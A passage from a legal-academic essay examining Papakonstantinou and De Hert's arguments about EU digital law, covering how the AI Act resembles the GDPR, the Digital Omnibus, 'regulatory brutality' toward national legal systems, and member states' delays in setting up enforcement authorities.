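Papakonstantinou and De Hert had anticipated the objection in a 2022 footnote. They admitted "external similarities" with the New Legislative Framework, which the Commission had acknowledged, but thought the GDPR's rights-based approach was unmistakable. They argued that the framework does not impose a principle of accountability on companies or oblige its authorities to be "impartial and objective", and that its Union Product Compliance Network looks nothing like the AI Board.

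None of the three is very convincing. For accountability, Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite draft articles of the AI Act that require providers and importers to give authorities, on request, the documents that demonstrate a system's conformity. The provider's duty is now in Article 21 of the Act. But a 2008 EU decision with model provisions for product safety laws puts almost the same duty on manufacturers. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance also requires authorities to act independently and impartially.

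Article 65 of the adopted AI Act gives each member state one representative on the AI Board and makes the European Data Protection Supervisor an observer. The board advises and assists the Commission and the member states. The European Data Protection Board, by contrast, consists of the heads of independent authorities and can settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The AI Board is arguably closer to the Union Product Compliance Network, which also brings together representatives of the member states, although Papakonstantinou and De Hert say the board does not resemble it.

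Provisions added to the AI Act after Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote support their claim of GDPR mimesis better. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This resembles the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, and Article 27 lets it complement one that the organisation has already done. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, which overlaps with rights under the GDPR. A court in Sofia has asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret Article 86.

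According to Kaminski and Selbst, both articles appear to be ad hoc responses to joint criticism from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which had asked for individual rights, including a right to explanation. The AI Act therefore became more like the GDPR after Papakonstantinou and De Hert had analysed it. The change apparently happened because data protection regulators asked for something they saw was missing, not because the GDPR's success had "dulled" lawmakers' imagination, the reason the two scholars suggested in 2022.

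Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, and the authority handles the complaint through its ordinary procedures. Someone who complains under the GDPR can also take the authority to court or sue the company directly. The AI Act creates neither right, and whether people can sue the authority depends on national law. This bears on Papakonstantinou and De Hert's worry about public expectations, because a person who knows the GDPR could easily expect more from Article 85 than it offers.

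Kaminski and Selbst draw the opposite lesson from this: they would have liked more of the GDPR in the AI Act. They find it "bizarre" that a law meant partly to protect fundamental rights gives individuals so few rights of their own, and they worry that fewer cases about those rights will reach the Court of Justice. Their objection seems the stronger one for Article 85, which provides a complaint procedure but no way to enforce it.

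The adopted Act also weakens the complaint about multiplying agencies, because member states can give the work to authorities they already have. Kaminski and Selbst report that Finland planned to use existing market surveillance authorities, Italy its cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg and Malta their data protection authorities. Others, such as Poland and Romania, opted for new bodies.

### The Digital Omnibus

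The Commission has since accepted part of the complaint about complexity. Its Digital Omnibus proposals would amend the GDPR, the e-privacy rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, and the Commission expected them to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI amendments moved quickly, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

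The rest is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Irish presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

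Two parts of the package are directly relevant to the case against copying. The Commission wants to fold the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, which would leave companies with one fewer law to reconcile. It also proposed a single EU entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, to address overlapping duties in several laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council prefers an entry point in each member state, with steps towards a common framework for notifications.

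The GDPR's own vocabulary has proved harder to change. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected this change, but they want new rules on pseudonymised data (data with names and other direct identifiers replaced) and want to make it easier to use personal data to train AI.

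## Imposing new rules on national legal systems (regulatory brutality)

Regulatory brutality is an "almost complete disregard" for national legal systems in the content of EU technology laws. According to Papakonstantinou and De Hert, the EU imposes new terms, procedures, principles and public bodies from above, without much thought for how they will fit with each country's existing law. They say these laws lack "backwards compatibility", a computing term for the ability of new software to work with older systems.

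Papakonstantinou and De Hert accept that the EU passes its digital laws properly, but they object to what the laws contain. National governments vote in the Council, citizens elect the Parliament, and the Commission observes subsidiarity, the rule that the EU acts only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves. Subsidiarity is easy to satisfy for online platforms and AI systems because they operate across borders, but a law that satisfies it can still fit badly into national law.

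Regulatory brutality also differs from maximum harmonisation, where an EU law leaves member states practically no room for different rules on the same subject. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that the AI Act could pre-empt legitimate national policy on AI in this way. Papakonstantinou and De Hert ask how EU rules interact with a country's existing agencies, courts and procedures, rather than how far the country may deviate from those rules. This interaction could be a problem even for a country that has no wish to deviate.

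Papakonstantinou and De Hert also distinguish brutality from primacy, the principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. They write that primacy always involves some brutality, because the national rule has to give way. But they consider primacy irrelevant to most digital law, where they see no national rule for EU law to override.

### Cybersecurity, AI and the Belgian data protection authority

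Their first example is the NIS Directive of 2016. Besides the new authorities and reporting duties, it introduced legal categories such as "digital service providers" and required every member state to write a national strategy and set up a team to respond to security incidents. Most, if not all, member states had nothing comparable before, though a few had duties for single sectors, such as healthcare.

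The AI Act follows the same pattern, with new definitions, a new procedure for classifying systems as high-risk and new national authorities. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect problems in fitting these authorities into ordinary public administration. An EU law may give an agency investigative powers that national law reserves for other bodies. Staff who fit nowhere in the civil service may struggle to get paid and insured, and confusion between the roles of courts and agencies can delay help for the people the law is meant to protect. The two scholars admit that these problems are peripheral to the laws.

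Papakonstantinou and De Hert's most concrete example is Belgium. Before the GDPR, Belgium enforced data protection through criminal sanctions and civil proceedings. Its data protection authority had no coercive powers, and the country had no experience of administrative fines in this field. They write in a footnote that the GDPR "brutally" forced Belgium to change.

In July 2021 the Commission formally complained to Belgium about the authority's independence. Newman (2021) reported in *Belgian lawmakers weigh response to EU charges that privacy watchdog lacks independence* that lawmakers were considering dismissing some or all of the authority's management board. The following year the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022) checked a Belgian bill against the GDPR's rules on independence, including those on recruiting and managing the authority's staff. Papakonstantinou and De Hert have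 this kind of administrative detail in mind.

But De Hert has elsewhere blamed Belgian policy makers. He signed an opinion piece by Degrave, Dehousse and colleagues (2022), *Pour une Autorité de protection des données indépendante et forte*, which accused them of controlling the data protection authority, bypassing it and ignoring its recommendations. On that account, the EU's demand was right and Belgian politicians were resisting it.

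### Brownsword's two mind-sets and the "necessary evil"

Roger Brownsword describes two ways lawmakers can approach new technology. Under regulatory-instrumentalism, rules are means to policy goals, and a good rule achieves its goal. Under coherentism, a good rule is consistent with the rest of the law. Suppose a government wants to stop dangerous AI products quickly. An instrumentalist would ask which agency could do it fastest, and a coherentist would ask whether that agency's powers are consistent with the country's principles on searches, fines and appeals. Brownsword thinks technology is moving lawmakers towards instrumentalism.

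Papakonstantinou and De Hert take a contrast between coherentism and instrumentalism that was meant for a single legal system and apply it to two. They assume that national law developed under coherentism and that the EU now takes an instrumentalist approach to technology law. Brutality occurs when the two collide and national law loses some of its coherence. The assumption about national law is doubtful, because national parliaments also pass technology laws to get quick results.

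Papakonstantinou and De Hert defend some brutality. They quote Brownsword's view that coherentism suits "relatively static and stable communities", and add that new technologies require a fast response and that other powers are competing to regulate them. They conclude that brutality is a "necessary evil" if Europe wants to stay among the world's leading regulators. This shows at most that speed is worth some incoherence, not that the EU had to accept as much as it did. More attention to national procedures might have added little time to negotiations that often last years.

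Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that EU law must not "break the basics" of any member state's legal system. They think the risk of damaging the national legal order and alienating the people who live under it outweighs any gain from doing so. They suggest writing this as a new principle into the digital laws, or amending Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the Commission to consult widely "in order to ensure that the Union's actions are coherent and transparent". They would add the words "in particular in view of Article 4 para. 2", a reference to the EU's duty to respect the national identities of its member states.

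The proposed amendment to Article 11(3) would do little. That article is about consultation, so amending it would change how the Commission prepares laws, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert say the problem is the laws' content. It also refers to the coherence of the EU's own actions, not of national law. Article 4(2) already binds the EU without a cross-reference, and it protects fundamental political and constitutional structures, so Belgium's practice of enforcing data protection through the criminal courts would hardly qualify. A principle in the digital laws themselves would be easier to adopt and more useful, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert don't propose wording for one.

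### Whether primacy is irrelevant

Papakonstantinou and De Hert take their account of primacy from the legal scholar Bruno De Witte, who says primacy matters only when two rules conflict and both could apply to the same facts. They reason that there can be no conflict where a country has no law on AI or data sharing.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert have shown that many countries lack specialised law on subjects such as AI, but their own examples suggest that EU rules can still conflict with national law. If national law lets only the police search business premises and an EU regulation also gives that power to a new agency, both rules apply to the same search and primacy decides between them. The national rule doesn't have to come from a law on AI, because primacy also covers conflicts with general administrative and criminal law.

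Another of their examples may involve no conflict. They say that national laws must already have defined "data" and "metadata", which the Data Governance Act defines again. They name no such law, and a definition in an EU regulation normally applies only for the purposes of that regulation, so two definitions can coexist. Brutality is most useful as a separate concept for describing this milder friction, where the rules don't contradict each other but officials still have to make them work together.

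### Whether regulations are to blame

Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that national law has to do all the adjusting because regulations apply directly: "the newcomer is not allowed to budge even an inch". But their first example, the NIS Directive, is not a regulation, and neither is the 1996 Database Directive, which they cite for creating a right that national laws had never contained.

They also overstate the move to regulations when they write that the EU has used regulations wherever it has revised its older digital directives in recent years. NIS 2, which replaced the NIS Directive, is also a directive, as they note elsewhere in the article. Svobodová finds that most of the new "Acts" did not replace a directive.

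Papakonstantinou and De Hert use "act-ification" to mean giving laws official names when they discuss titles, but in their discussion of brutality they describe EU law as directly applicable "by virtue of the act-ification phenomenon", as if the word meant choosing regulations over directives. Giving a law an official name doesn't make it directly applicable. The Commission proposed the Soil Monitoring Law, for instance, as a directive.

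Directives can be as rigid as regulations. The 1995 Data Protection Directive required national authorities to act "with complete independence", and Germany, Austria and Hungary all lost cases over it at the EU's Court of Justice. The legal scholar Steve Peers (2014) explains that Germany's authorities were under too much political oversight, that Austria's formally belonged to the civil service, and that Hungary had cut short its supervisor's term. Austria's case illustrates an EU demand that did not suit a national administration. Papakonstantinou and De Hert nevertheless describe the directive as a "notable exception" to brutality because it grew out of national laws.

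A regulation can leave important choices open. Under the Digital Services Act, each member state chooses its own coordinating body and sets its own penalties within EU limits. How specific a law is about national institutions seems to matter more than whether it is a directive or a regulation.

### National laws that came first

The strongest version of the brutality claim is that the EU "regulates in void". Papakonstantinou and De Hert say national law on a new technology is either missing or too recent to have become part of the legal order.

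This is roughly true of cybersecurity in 2016 and of the Data Governance Act, whose explanatory memorandum, Papakonstantinou and De Hert note, does not give harmonising national laws as an aim, but it is not true of online platforms. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million, and Austria passed a similar law in 2020. In January 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act but long before its adoption, Germany gave its competition authority special powers over the largest digital companies. The Digital Services Act's recitals cite the growing number of national laws as a reason for an EU law.

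France passed a law in 2020 requiring pornographic websites to check their users' ages. Companies based in other member states challenged the French rules under the e-Commerce Directive's "country of origin" principle, according to SCL's *CJEU clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border regulation* (2026). Under this principle, an online service answers mainly to the law of the country where it is established. Courts had to decide whether the national law conflicted with EU law, and in June 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that member states may require such checks under certain conditions, as it announced in *Information society services* (2026).

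Papakonstantinou and De Hert could reply that laws only a few years old were barely established. That is a fair answer for Germany's 2017 law, but it weakens the claim considerably, because a few recent laws are not a void. The reply does not work for Belgium, which by their own account already had a data protection law in 1995. The GDPR caused difficulty there because the country had an established way of enforcing such a law.

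### Delays in setting up authorities

Some countries have struggled to set up the authorities that EU digital laws require, as one would expect if these laws fit national systems badly. Every member state had until 17 February 2024 to name a Digital Services Coordinator. These difficulties matter because national authorities enforce the Digital Services Act against all but the largest platforms and search engines, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*.

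In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against six countries under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia to designate*, 2024). In May 2025 it took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice; Spain had been added to the list, and Estonia and Slovakia were no longer on it. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes five Member States to CJEU for failing to fulfil* called them the "last five", though MLex's *Five EU countries referred to top court for digital rulebook enforcement failure* (2025) notes that Bulgaria received a formal warning the same day. According to the Commission's *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court for DSA implementation*, Poland had no coordinator, the other four had named one without giving it the necessary powers, and none of the five had set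 penalties.

In Poland the cause was mainly political. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a first bill in January 2026, calling it "Orwellian". Notes From Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content* (2026) reports that the government then split the bill in two. In September Nawrocki signed the part that made the head of the telecoms regulator the coordinator, a role that began on 6 November, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Od fal radiowych po cyfrowe bezpieczeństwo* (2026). A week later he vetoed the other part, which would have let officials order certain illegal content blocked, because he thought it could lead to "censorship". Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień* reports that Poland is the only EU country whose coordinator cannot block illegal content.

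The Polish parliament twice passed a bill that gave the EU's rules a place in national law, and the president blocked it over how the new powers might be used. This doesn't clearly show a clash with national traditions, though Papakonstantinou and De Hert might see one, since how much power officials should have over speech is partly a legal question.

The cause is harder to determine in the other four countries. Investigative powers and penalties usually need new legislation. Papakonstantinou and De Hert predict trouble at this step, but a busy or divided parliament also delays legislation. Most member states put these powers and penalties in place under the same regulation, so any legal obstacles did not apply everywhere.

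Similar gaps occur outside digital law. In November 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities that the EU's deforestation regulation required them to name by the end of 2023, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every product except rubber. That looks more like ordinary administrative neglect than a clash of legal traditions.

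There is less evidence on the AI Act. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor, which left people there without a domestic route for complaints. Countries can give this work to existing authorities, so a poor fit with national law is not an obvious explanation for the delay.

The delays weaken the "necessary evil" argument, whatever caused them, because speed was supposed to justify the disruption. Poland went more than two and a half years past the deadline without a working coordinator.

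### A newly confident legislator

Papakonstantinou and De Hert attribute all three traits to "new-found confidence" among EU technology lawmakers. They see the naming of laws as a willingness to address Europeans directly instead of through national parliaments, the copying of the GDPR as faith in a model that worked, and brutality as a readiness to impose new rules "no matter the cost". They say that none of these traits was present a few years earlier, and that together the three are early signs of a new way of making law, led by technology.

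Papakonstantinou and De Hert also write that the draft AI Act "essentially vindicated" all three of their ideas. The draft was a real test of act-ification and GDPR mimesis, because they had published those two ideas before it came out. They added regulatory brutality only afterwards, so the draft could not confirm it as a prediction.

Confidence is a plausible motive, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert infer it entirely from the laws, citing no interviews or internal documents. Each trait also has another explanation. Heinemann traces the word "Act" to one department's habits, and Svobodová traces the names to the EU's global ambitions. Copying the GDPR could as easily show caution or, as Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest, a lack of imagination. Their examples of regulatory brutality go back to the 1996 database law, so the brutality can hardly be a product of recent confidence.

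Papakonstantinou and De Hert are more convincing when they point out that the Commission acted on data sharing and AI before most countries had legislated, which it had not done on data protection. This is a real shift in how Europe makes technology law, though they concede that "a unified strategic approach is still missing".
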